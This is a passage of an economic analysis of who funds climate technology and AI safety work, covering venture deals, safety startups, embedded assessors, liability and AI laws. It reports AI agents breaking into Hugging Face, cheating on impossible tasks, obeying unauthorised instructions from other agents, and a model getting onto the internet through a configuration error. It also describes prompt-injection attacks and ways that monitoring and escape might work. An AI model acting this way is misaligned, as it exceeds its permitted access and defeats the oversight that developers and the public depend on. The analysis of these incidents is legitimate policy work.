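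Uncertainty about policy seems to deter investors as well. Noailly, Nowzohour and van den Heuvel found in an earlier paper, *Does Environmental Policy Uncertainty Hinder Investments Towards a Low-Carbon Economy?*, that clean technology startups were less likely to raise venture capital when newspapers described more uncertainty about environmental policy.

### Subsidies compared with stricter rules

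The type of climate policy may affect which companies investors back. *Not All Policies Are Created Equal* (Liu, 2024) compared national climate policies with venture deals worldwide from 2000 to 2022. More deals followed when a country adopted subsidies or regulations, such as building codes and vehicle standards. Strategies and targets had no clear effect, and taxes and other measures that raise companies' costs were associated with fewer deals.

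However, startups founded after a country adopted taxes or regulations went on to raise more rounds, reach an exit more often and become inactive less often, while those founded after new subsidies did worse. Subsidies also steered a larger share of investment towards brand-new companies. Liu's findings resemble van den Heuvel and Popp's account of the months before Brown's election, in which the prospect of support brought weaker companies into the market.

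The finding on taxes is awkward for van den Heuvel and Popp, who want a carbon price to encourage investment. One possible explanation is that carbon taxes of $1 and $100 a tonne each count as one policy in Liu's data, but only a high enough price creates a customer, as the cement plant in the first section showed. Liu also has to assume that, after allowing for a country's economy and past investment, the timing of new policies is as good as random. A government that subsidises solar power because its solar companies are struggling would break that assumption and make subsidies look less effective than they are.

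*Climate tech 2.0* (2023), by Cornelli, Frost and colleagues, is more favourable to subsidies. In any quarter, an American climate company had about a 2.7% chance of raising venture capital. A government subsidy raised this to about 5.7% when its effect was greatest. The effect was strongest for technologies that nobody had yet patented. Agencies try to pick promising companies, though, so some of the subsidised companies would probably have attracted investors anyway. The paper also found that investors did better in the second wave of climate investment, from 2014 to 2021, than in the first. By then they were putting more of their money into mature companies and software. Part of the improvement may have been luck, since the data end in 2021, when stock market investors were paying very high prices for companies like Nikola.

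Lending to the customers of clean energy companies may also increase venture investment. Green banks are government-funded lenders that finance solar panels, efficient buildings and other proven technology, and they rarely lend to startups. *Government-Funded Green Banks*, by Rizzi, Xu and Yoo, uses difference-in-differences to study American counties between 2015 and 2023. In the four years after a county received its first green bank loan, its climate startups closed 8.5% to 11.6% more venture deals than the comparison with other counties and startups would predict. Deals had been growing at similar rates in both groups before the loans, which makes the comparison more believable. Federal grants had no such effect on local venture investment. This doesn't directly contradict Cornelli and colleagues, because they followed the companies that received subsidies, while Rizzi and colleagues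 also looked at other companies in the county.

### After the 2025 tax credit cuts

The budget law of July 2025, which cut demand for Tesla's credits and ended the tax credit for electric car buyers that September, also restricted the tax credits for wind and solar power. Projects could generally keep the credits if construction began by July 4, 2026. Those that start later must be producing power by the end of 2027 to qualify.

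Total American investment in clean technology reached a record $278 billion in 2025, 5% more than in 2024, but fell 23% in the last quarter from the quarter before, according to the *Clean Investment Monitor*, which the research firm Rhodium Group runs with MIT. Hannah Hess of Rhodium attributed the drop mainly to plunging electric car sales, according to Semafor's *EV sales drop caused decline in US clean investments, report finds*. Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that investment in the third quarter of 2026 was $59 billion, 22% less than a year earlier and the fourth quarter in a row of year-on-year decline.

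American policy can't be the only cause, because investment fell elsewhere too. Rhodium Group found that clean investment worldwide was 17% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The world invested nearly $2 trillion in 2025, so the drop was around $170 billion, more than the United States invests in clean technology in six months.

Many companies gave up on projects they had already announced. Bloomberg Law's *Report Shows Billions in Lost Clean Energy Jobs and Investments* (2026) cites the business group E2, which counted $34.8 billion of cancelled or reduced projects in 2025, nearly three times the $12.3 billion of new ones. According to Rhodium Group, developers announced $300 million of new wind projects in the second quarter of 2026, 96% less than in the previous quarter.

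Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026) shows that American capacity to make battery cells and solar cells still roughly doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, while forecasts of demand for these products fell. Factories take years to plan and build, so work on many of the new ones probably began under the old policy.

Household purchases, mostly of cars, home batteries and heat pumps, make up about half of this spending, so it is a poor guide to what venture funds are doing. Worldwide venture investment in climate companies actually rose 8% in 2025, to $40.5 billion, according to Stone's *'Tumultuous teenage years'*. In the first half of 2026 it reached $26.1 billion, up 55% from a year earlier, according to CTVC's *H1'26 climate tech funding up 55% to $26bn, thanks to data centers* (2026).

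About a third of that $26.1 billion went to low-carbon data centres, including $6.5 billion in two deals. Without data centres, the total was about $17.2 billion. The reported growth rate implies that the whole sector, including data centres, raised about $16.8 billion in the first half of 2025, so the rest of the sector grew little. The number of deals fell by 25%, and Latitude Media's *How the 2026 climate tech market is shaping up so far* (2026) reports that deals thinned out particularly among early-stage companies.

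AI companies' need for electricity seems to have taken over part of policy's role. ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026) links the recovery to this demand and notes that BloombergNEF had raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 by 83% since December. Data centre owners want reliable power quickly and will pay for it with or without government subsidies, which has helped nuclear and geothermal companies in particular. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Climate Tech VC Trends* (2026) also credits more stable policy. American policy had become less generous, but investors knew what it was, which fits the earlier finding on uncertainty.

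The cuts affected some clean technologies more than others. CTVC cites an MIT and Columbia study estimating that 74% of the clean energy capacity expected under the old tax credits will still be built by 2035. Most solar, battery and geothermal projects can make money without the full credits. The losses are mainly in offshore wind, hydrogen and some electric car factories.

Venture funding shows a similar divide. Investment in low-carbon fuels fell 56% in the first half of 2026, which CTVC attributes to the end of American subsidies and to European buyers waiting for policy reviews in 2027. Investment in companies that capture carbon or sell carbon credits fell 61%, to its lowest level since 2020. Few people would pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air for their own benefit, so these companies depend on policy or voluntary buyers. In mid-2026, for example, Amazon agreed to buy credits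 for two million tonnes of carbon stored by newly planted forests. CTVC estimates the cost at about $40 million.

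## Who pays AI safety companies today, and for what?

AI safety products, like climate products, differ in how much of their benefit goes to the buyer. A filter that stops a bank's chatbot from leaking customer records saves the bank money. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon mostly protects people who will never deal with the company that trained it.

In late 2026 the money for this work came from four groups.

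| Who pays | What they typically pay for | Whose losses it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | Security filters, monitoring, red-teaming | Their own |
| Frontier developers | Red-teaming, model evaluations, interpretability tools | Their own and the public's |
| Governments | Model evaluations, technical advice | The public's |
| Philanthropists | Model evaluations, published research | The public's |

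Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. People use interpretability tools to examine the calculations inside a model and work out why it behaves as it does.

### Businesses that use AI

A business that lets an AI agent read its email takes on a new security problem. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or web page, and the agent may follow them, for example by sending the attacker private files. Security filters check the text going into and out of a model and block anything suspicious. Monitoring tools record what an agent does and alert staff when it misbehaves.

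Larger firms have bought several startups that sell these products. F5, a networking and security company, announced in September 2025 that it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which makes filters and red-teaming tools. Two other security companies, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks, bought Lakera and Protect AI, respectively, the same year. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software lets companies attack their own AI applications before releasing them. OpenAI said that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 used the software.

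These products can sell without any new law because they reduce the buyer's own losses. Their effect on catastrophic risk is smaller and less direct. A filter that stops attackers from hijacking an agent matters a lot if the agent helps run a power grid, but most customers are protecting more ordinary systems. A filter on a bank's chatbot also does nothing about agents that a developer is testing internally, like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

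Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture fund for AI safety companies. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he describes three of its investments. Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against digital attacks, so the customer receives most of the benefit. The AI Underwriting Company is developing insurance standards for AI agents. Lucid Computing provides cryptographic proof of where in the world an AI model is running.

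Lucid's product could reduce both kinds of loss. A hospital might buy it to show that patient records never leave the country. A government could use the same kind of proof to check where powerful AI chips are operating, which would help it enforce export controls or an international agreement. But the hospital's purchase may also depend on policy, if the hospital is buying the product to comply with a law on where medical data can go.

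### Frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, stand to lose more from a failure than most of their customers do. They also have models that nobody outside the company has seen, so some of the work most directly relevant to catastrophic risk requires their permission.

Irregular tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its work. It raised $80 million in September 2025 from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. If a test shows that a model can break into corporate networks, the developer can add safeguards before release. This protects the developer from lawsuits and embarrassment, and the networks' owners from attack. But the developer decides how much testing to buy based on its own share of that benefit.

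Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times as staff struggled to understand how OpenAI's systems had caused security breaches that summer. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

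A price four times the February valuation suggests that the breaches made a developer much more eager to understand its own models, but it doesn't show how much anyone pays Goodfire for its services. An acquirer would also have gained the startup's researchers and kept them from competitors. Interpretability also has uses besides safety. A tool that shows why a model is cheating on its tests can also help engineers find out why it is bad at chemistry. Developers therefore have a reason to buy it even if no law requires them to, but some of the spending goes towards making models more capable.

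OpenAI was also in early talks to buy a conventional security firm in October 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. The firm, Trail of Bits, finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. OpenAI wanted to build a substantial cybersecurity business of its own, so it would be buying a safety company partly to sell to the businesses in the previous section.

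### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Both also joined a White House accord on superintelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These commitments were voluntary, made under political pressure after the Hugging Face attack.

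Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated that attack. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR takes no funding from AI companies, so Anthropic doesn't pay it, but METR does accept large amounts of free model use from these companies.

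OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November. METR is one of them, and its first task is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores on its attempts. Transluce, another nonprofit, is spending six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

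Apollo Research is assigning six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine developers' methods for controlling them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. OpenAI provides the computing power. Unlike METR, Apollo has an interest in selling safety tools, because it also offers a commercial product, Watcher.

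Goodfire's arrangement looks most like an ordinary sale. Its staff work inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's software to monitor and debug training runs, and report their findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. Goodfire is partly owned by Anthropic, whose closest competitor is OpenAI.

Even if developers paid for all of this work, the sums would be small. At an invented rate of $1 million per person per year, Apollo's assignment would cost

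6 people × 4/12 of a year × $1 million = $2 million

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets the condition that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, which makes the work harder to turn into a startup. A firm whose only clients are five frontier developers gets a fifth of its revenue from each on average, so losing any one of them would hurt the business. A nonprofit with outside donors or a large consultancy with thousands of other clients can meet the condition. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy.

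### What the developers allow

A developer that volunteers for an assessment can set its terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published its own list of areas for assessors to examine, and principles that included time to fix problems before publication. Transluce can ask for more material during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

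NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

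Anthropic gave METR wider access, but critics doubted that METR could act as a check on the company. Before the assessment began, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, and that some METR staff had close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

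METR's first major report from this period, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives some support to both sides. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which led to calls for new regulation, so METR was evidently willing to publish findings that caused trouble for its host. The report also discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the case.

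Redactions on that scale can be avoided. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models for a pilot study. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### Governments and philanthropists

METR takes no money from the companies it assesses and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from other donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also supports METR, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

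These payers come closest to buying the public good described in the first section, since a donor to METR gets no private product in return. But the amount donated limits how much of this work gets done. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it competes for researchers with AI companies, whose pay has soared, and that fundraising therefore constrains its hiring to some degree. An evaluator with paying customers could in principle raise its prices as salaries rose, but METR has to persuade its donors to give more.

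Some for-profit companies also depend on public and research money. Andon Labs, which came through Y Combinator, tests how AI agents behave when they run things for long periods. It is best known for a 2025 experiment with Anthropic in which a model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's early days, when GPT-4 was still the model people worried about. He writes that the founders' first idea failed, but three weeks after changing course they had revenue. They had found one good customer through contacts in the AI safety community and built what that customer needed, though they hadn't yet settled on a product. Their second big customer came through Y Combinator.

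Andon sold mainly to researchers, and Petersson thought many other AI safety startups sold to researchers or governments. There are plenty of academic researchers, but most have little money.

### The case for selling safety without new laws

Ralston expects safety to become a large industry because people will not use AI widely unless they trust it. Billions of passengers fly each year without much thought, after decades of work to make air travel safe. Cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, made online business possible by protecting companies and their customers. If AI follows the same path, companies that sell safety will help their customers sell AI.

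Others who favour safety startups add that a nonprofit can work for years on something that impresses donors but helps nobody, while a startup would find out much sooner because customers wouldn't buy it. Startups can also raise more money than philanthropy is likely to provide, and offer shares to attract staff who might otherwise join a frontier developer.

They also point out that companies other than those that train the models can run safety checks. Card networks and payment processors can stop payment fraud, just as banks can. Similarly, an AI agent's request may pass through several companies' software before it has any effect, and each company could check it. A government can more easily require such a check once it is on sale. On this view, startups should build the product before the law exists rather than wait for policy to create a market.

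The cybersecurity comparison works best where a breach hurts the company that failed to prevent it. In 2016, attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take over huge numbers of poorly protected cameras and routers, then used them to knock much of the American internet offline for several hours. The cameras' owners had little reason to pay for better security, since their cameras mostly kept working. Catastrophic AI risk is more like this case, where the harm fell mostly on others. Aviation safety also depends on law, since regulators decide which aircraft can fly. Airlines have their own reason to prevent crashes too, because their passengers are on board.

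Customers' decisions are also a weaker guide to a product's value when much of the benefit goes to other people. A chatbot filter that nobody buys probably isn't very good, but a tool for preventing an engineered pandemic could fail to sell either because it is useless or because it is worth far more to the world than to any one customer.

Ralston accepts part of this. He writes that existential threats from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals are unlikely to be solved by "purely profit-driven solutions" and need public investment and international cooperation. His case is therefore strongest for security and reliability products, and it doesn't settle who will pay for other safety work.

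### Does revenue pull companies away from catastrophic risk?

A startup that needs revenue will tend to build what its customers want. Suppose it has a tool for detecting whether a model is hiding its intentions. Five frontier developers might use the tool, while thousands of businesses would buy a version that catches chatbots giving wrong refunds. Its investors would have good reason to prefer the refund version, and the founders could easily justify each step toward it as a way to pay for the original work.

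Petersson, who favours safety startups, describes the trade-off with a formula:

impact = magnitude × direction

A company's impact is its magnitude (how much influence it has) multiplied by its direction (how much good that influence does). Growing quickly increases magnitude but can worsen direction, because the company may hire people who care less about the mission and give votes to investors who put profit first. A hypothetical company that became ten times as influential while its work became a fifth as useful would still double its impact. But if it stopped working on catastrophic risk entirely, no amount of growth would make up for that.

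OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to benefit humanity, added a for-profit arm in 2019 and is now one of the companies whose systems the assessors are investigating. Critics often cite it, but it is weak evidence that a firm selling monitoring or evaluations would drift from its mission, because OpenAI sells AI itself and so earns more by making its models more capable. Nonprofits can drift too, towards whatever donors like or journals will publish. The products safety vendors have chosen to sell are more relevant evidence, and most of the companies acquired in 2025 and 2026 protect businesses from hackers. That doesn't prove drift, since some, such as CalypsoAI, were security firms from the start, but it does indicate that a founder hoping to sell a company would look to security.

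The number of customers matters as much as their motives. In the first section's example, a venture fund needed each of its two successes to sell for nearly $1.3 billion. At a price of ten times yearly profit, each company would need to make about $130 million in profit a year. That is $13,000 per customer if it sells to 10,000 businesses, but $6.5 million per customer if it sells to 20 developers, governments and research institutes.

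Petersson's advice for dealing with the small pool of customers is to "charge more", because customers with a real need will negotiate before they leave, and in AI safety they often have no other supplier. This may work for a specialised test that only one company can run. It is harder for a startup that wants to assess frontier developers, because METR and Transluce already do this without charging a fee.

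## Why does so little private money go to reducing catastrophic AI risk?

Suppose a catastrophe caused by one developer's AI would do $1 trillion of damage, and a safety product cuts its yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. All the figures in this example are invented. The product's yearly value to society is the cut in probability multiplied by the damage:

0.001 × $1,000 billion = $1 billion

The developer gains only the damages it can expect to avoid. A court might not hold it liable, since the victims would have to prove what caused the disaster. Even if they won, the developer couldn't pay out more than it owns. The product's value to the developer is therefore

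cut in probability × chance of liability × the smaller of the damage and the developer's assets

With a 50% chance of liability and $100 billion of assets, that is

0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $50 million

If the product costs $200 million a year, society would gain $800 million from its use, but the developer would lose $150 million by buying it.

### Damages that nobody can collect

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that such a company disregards any liability beyond its assets. The company therefore has less reason to reduce the chance of a disaster, and may have no reason to reduce the damage. A product that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would be worth nothing to a developer with $100 billion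 in assets, because it would lose all $100 billion either way.

If the developer could pay the full $1 trillion, the original product would be worth $500 million to it. So its limited assets explain $450 million of the $950 million gap between private and social value, and uncertainty about liability explains the rest. In the worst cases the chance of liability drops to zero because, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, nobody could sue over human extinction.

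Some developers now have more money than the one in the example. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. That would raise the product's private value to about $66 million. However, Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so its suppliers might have claims on the same money. Anthropic could probably pay for a $20 billion disaster in full. The judgment-proof problem is worst for small developers and the very largest disasters.

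The formula also leaves out the future profits that a developer would lose, along with its current assets, if it went bankrupt. If investors valued the developer at $500 billion, and a court judgment would wipe all of that out, the product would be worth $250 million a year to the developer's owners. They would buy it at $200 million but would still turn down a product that cost $300 million and was worth $1 billion to society.

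### Competition between developers

Safety work takes time and computing power that a developer could use to stay ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a safety measure delayed a model and a developer of that size lost 1% of its quarterly revenue as a result, the loss would be $168 million, more than three times the $50 million the product was worth in the first calculation. Profit would fall by less, because serving fewer customers uses less computing power.

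City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason developers pushed ahead with technology they believed could cause human extinction. Anthropic supports slowing down if the whole industry does, but Mowshowitz reads its stock market filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise called for collective action and for government interventions "that shift incentives".

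Competition can also encourage safety when customers notice failures. A developer whose model invents refund policies or deletes files will lose business to a more reliable rival. But customers can't compare how well developers prevent disasters that have never happened.

### Few buyers, and most have their own teams

Suppose five developers each face the risk in the example and would pay up to $50 million a year to reduce it. A seller could take in at most $250 million a year for protection worth $5 billion to society. That revenue might still support one good startup, but each developer could push the price down by threatening to do the work itself.

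AI developers often do their own safety work. OpenAI's new monitoring system, for example, starts with detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. An outside firm could sell similar software but would need deep access to models that OpenAI guards closely.

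AI developers spend money on their own safety teams even when AI safety companies have weak sales, but that spending doesn't give startups any revenue to show investors. Developers seldom publish what these teams cost, so outsiders can't easily tell how much private money safety work receives.

### Selling protection against something that hasn't happened

A bank can count the attacks that its security filter blocks, but an AI developer can't count the catastrophes that a safety product prevents. If five developers each had a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about one a century. If all five bought a product that halved this risk, there would be about one every two centuries. Developers would probably see no catastrophe for decades whether the product was excellent or useless, so they have little reason to pay more for an excellent one.

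Aviation and nuclear power deal with rare disasters partly through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

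Developers can use smaller incidents to test their safeguards. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested its latest monitoring system on records of the attack and concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation, so this was an easier test than catching an unfamiliar kind of failure.

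### Benefits that rivals share

The free-riding described in the first section also affects the safety research that developers need. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, treats this research as a public good. Suppose a new technique costs $150 million to develop and would be worth $50 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $250 million, but none would spend $150 million to gain $50 million, especially if it could wait for a rival to publish the technique.

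A startup could solve this problem by developing the technique and licensing it to all five developers for $40 million each. This works only if patents or secrecy stop the developers from copying the technique. Much safety research consists of ideas that a developer's own staff could reproduce from a paper.

Companies sometimes pay for safety together when an accident at one of them hurts them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and grades them. They had seen that a single accident could turn the public against the whole industry. Federal regulators could also take away an operator's licence, which gave the institute's advice more force.

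### When does a developer stop spending on safety?

The first section mentioned an argument that developers had weak commercial incentives for serious safety work until July 2026. It relies on a simple model. Safety spending helps a developer commercially by protecting its brand and by preventing harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. The developer therefore keeps funding safety until

commercial return on the next dollar of safety = commercial return on the next dollar of capabilities

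In an example with invented numbers, every $100 million a company spends on making models more capable returns $140 million. The company does the most useful safety work first, so each further $100 million spent on safety returns less than the last. A public incident doubles the returns on safety spending because customers and regulators start to take notice.

| Safety spending (invented figures) | Return before the incident | Return after the incident |
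|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| Second $100 million | $150 million | $300 million |
| Third $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Fourth $100 million | $75 million | $150 million |
| Fifth $100 million | $60 million | $120 million |

The developer spends $200 million on safety before the incident and $400 million after it, regardless of how much the public would benefit from another $100 million.

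Safety spending can also fall when the return on capabilities rises, even if no one decides that AI is less dangerous. If the return on capabilities rose from $140 million to $160 million before the incident, the developer would stop spending on safety after the first $100 million.

Donations may have less effect than they seem to. Suppose a developer plans to spend $200 million on safety, and a charity does half of that work for free. The developer then pays only for the other half and moves the $100 million it saved to capabilities, so the amount of safety work doesn't change. This doesn't happen with research that protects the public but has no commercial use, because the developer wouldn't have funded it.

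A startup can do better by making safety work cheaper. If it offered each $100 million block of work for $50 million, the developer would compare the return on a block with the $70 million it could get by spending $50 million on capabilities. The developer would then buy four blocks before the incident instead of two, for the same total price.

The model assumes that executives know these returns, although they can't measure the chance of a rare disaster. It also assumes that they care only about money, except that some companies may fund work against existential risk for other reasons. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns investors that the company must by law balance their financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. This duty lets its managers spend more on safety than the model predicts, but doesn't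 specify how much.

### Did spending rise after the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's conduct before the attack is consistent with weak incentives, although carelessness could also explain it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning but didn't run it on the evaluations that led to the attack.

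Spending clearly rose afterwards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" without giving a total, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which is only part of OpenAI's computing. If that work cost $1 billion a year to run (an invented figure), monitoring would add about $200 million. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for this. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls it "a substantial compute tax" and suspects that the stock market would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been listed.

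Investigating the attack cost less. Experts estimated in early August that the computing alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By October, OpenAI was spending half a million dollars a day examining its agents' activity, according to Antipov (2026), in *50 петабайт улик*, a Russian news report. At that rate, it would spend another $15 million a month.

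The delays may have cost OpenAI the most. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. OpenAI also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, until they met its safety standards.

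The attack wasn't the only reason for the rise in spending. In early August OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra, and it told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. More capable models would have justified some extra security anyway. The rise is also evidence mainly about the company whose agents carried out the attack, since Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down.

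Most of the new work addressed failures that people had already seen. OpenAI's new alignment training, for example, teaches agents to stop when a task is impossible instead of cheating, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, after its agents failed at both in July. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that many organisations had told him they needed to improve their cybersecurity with unprecedented speed. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the cybersecurity market, but such a reaction to a publicised hack is plausible.

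Some of this spending should also reduce catastrophic risk. An AI system that escaped human control would probably have to evade monitoring and break into other computers, as the agents did in July. OpenAI also did more than repair known faults when it delayed its largest training run, because it wanted more evidence of how its models behave before building a stronger one. But the attack gave developers less new commercial reason to work on dangers it didn't expose, such as models that help people design pathogens.

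Little of the new spending seems to have gone to startups. OpenAI mainly used its own staff and computing power, and brought in CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, to advise on the investigation. The assessors described in the previous section came later, and some of them worked without pay.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed, for a victim, to negotiate. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the company's chief executive met OpenAI's leaders and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. The millions of people whom a catastrophe might hurt cannot negotiate with a developer in advance.

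### Carbon dioxide comes in tonnes

Governments can put a price on carbon dioxide because they can count it. Burning a given amount of a fuel releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, so a regulator can estimate a factory's emissions from its fuel records. The paper mill in the second section could work out how many emissions allowances a heat pump would save it, and the seller could use the same figure in its sales pitch.

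Catastrophic AI risk has no agreed unit, and people's estimates of its probability differ too much for probability to serve as one. City AM reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who thought the risk in this section's first example was a thousand times smaller would value halving it at $1 million a year instead of $1 billion. A regulator who based a charge on either estimate could not defend it in court.

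Quantities that are easier to measure have other problems. Weil argues against an AI tax because model size doesn't reflect how careful a developer is, and the same is true of computing power. Charging developers for each safety incident they report would penalise those that look hardest for problems.

One proposal would let investors put a price on catastrophic AI risk. A catastrophe bond pays investors a regular income, but they can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a version in which an AI developer would make the payments. Suppose investors ask for $50 million a year, on top of ordinary interest, to put $1 billion at risk. They would break even on average if the disaster had a 5% chance of happening each year. If investors accepted $40 million because the developer used a safety product, the developer would save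 $10 million a year, and the product's seller could charge up to that amount. However, the contract would need a precise definition of the disaster, and investors would have no better record of past catastrophes than anyone else.

Without a unit of risk, governments can't pay developers according to how much risk they remove, or let them trade reductions as carmakers trade credits. Governments can require specific work, such as a test or an audit, but this creates customers for whoever does the work whether or not it makes a catastrophe less likely.

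## Which AI laws oblige developers to buy outside safety work, and how large is that market?

Only one American law, enacted by Illinois in July 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to hire an outside safety auditor, starting in 2028. The European Union's AI Act comes close to creating a second obligation through a voluntary code that most of the largest developers have signed. Other laws make developers publish information about their own safety work, or set rules for auditors without requiring developers to hire them.

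The table shows where the main laws and proposals stood in early December 2026. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers.

| Measure | Who must buy | What | How often | From whom | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | – | – | – | Up to $1 million per violation of its disclosure rules | In force since January 2026 |
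| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance audit | Yearly | Independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Signed; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | – | – | – | None for going without an audit | Signed; IVO rules due by 2028, auditor registry by 2029 |
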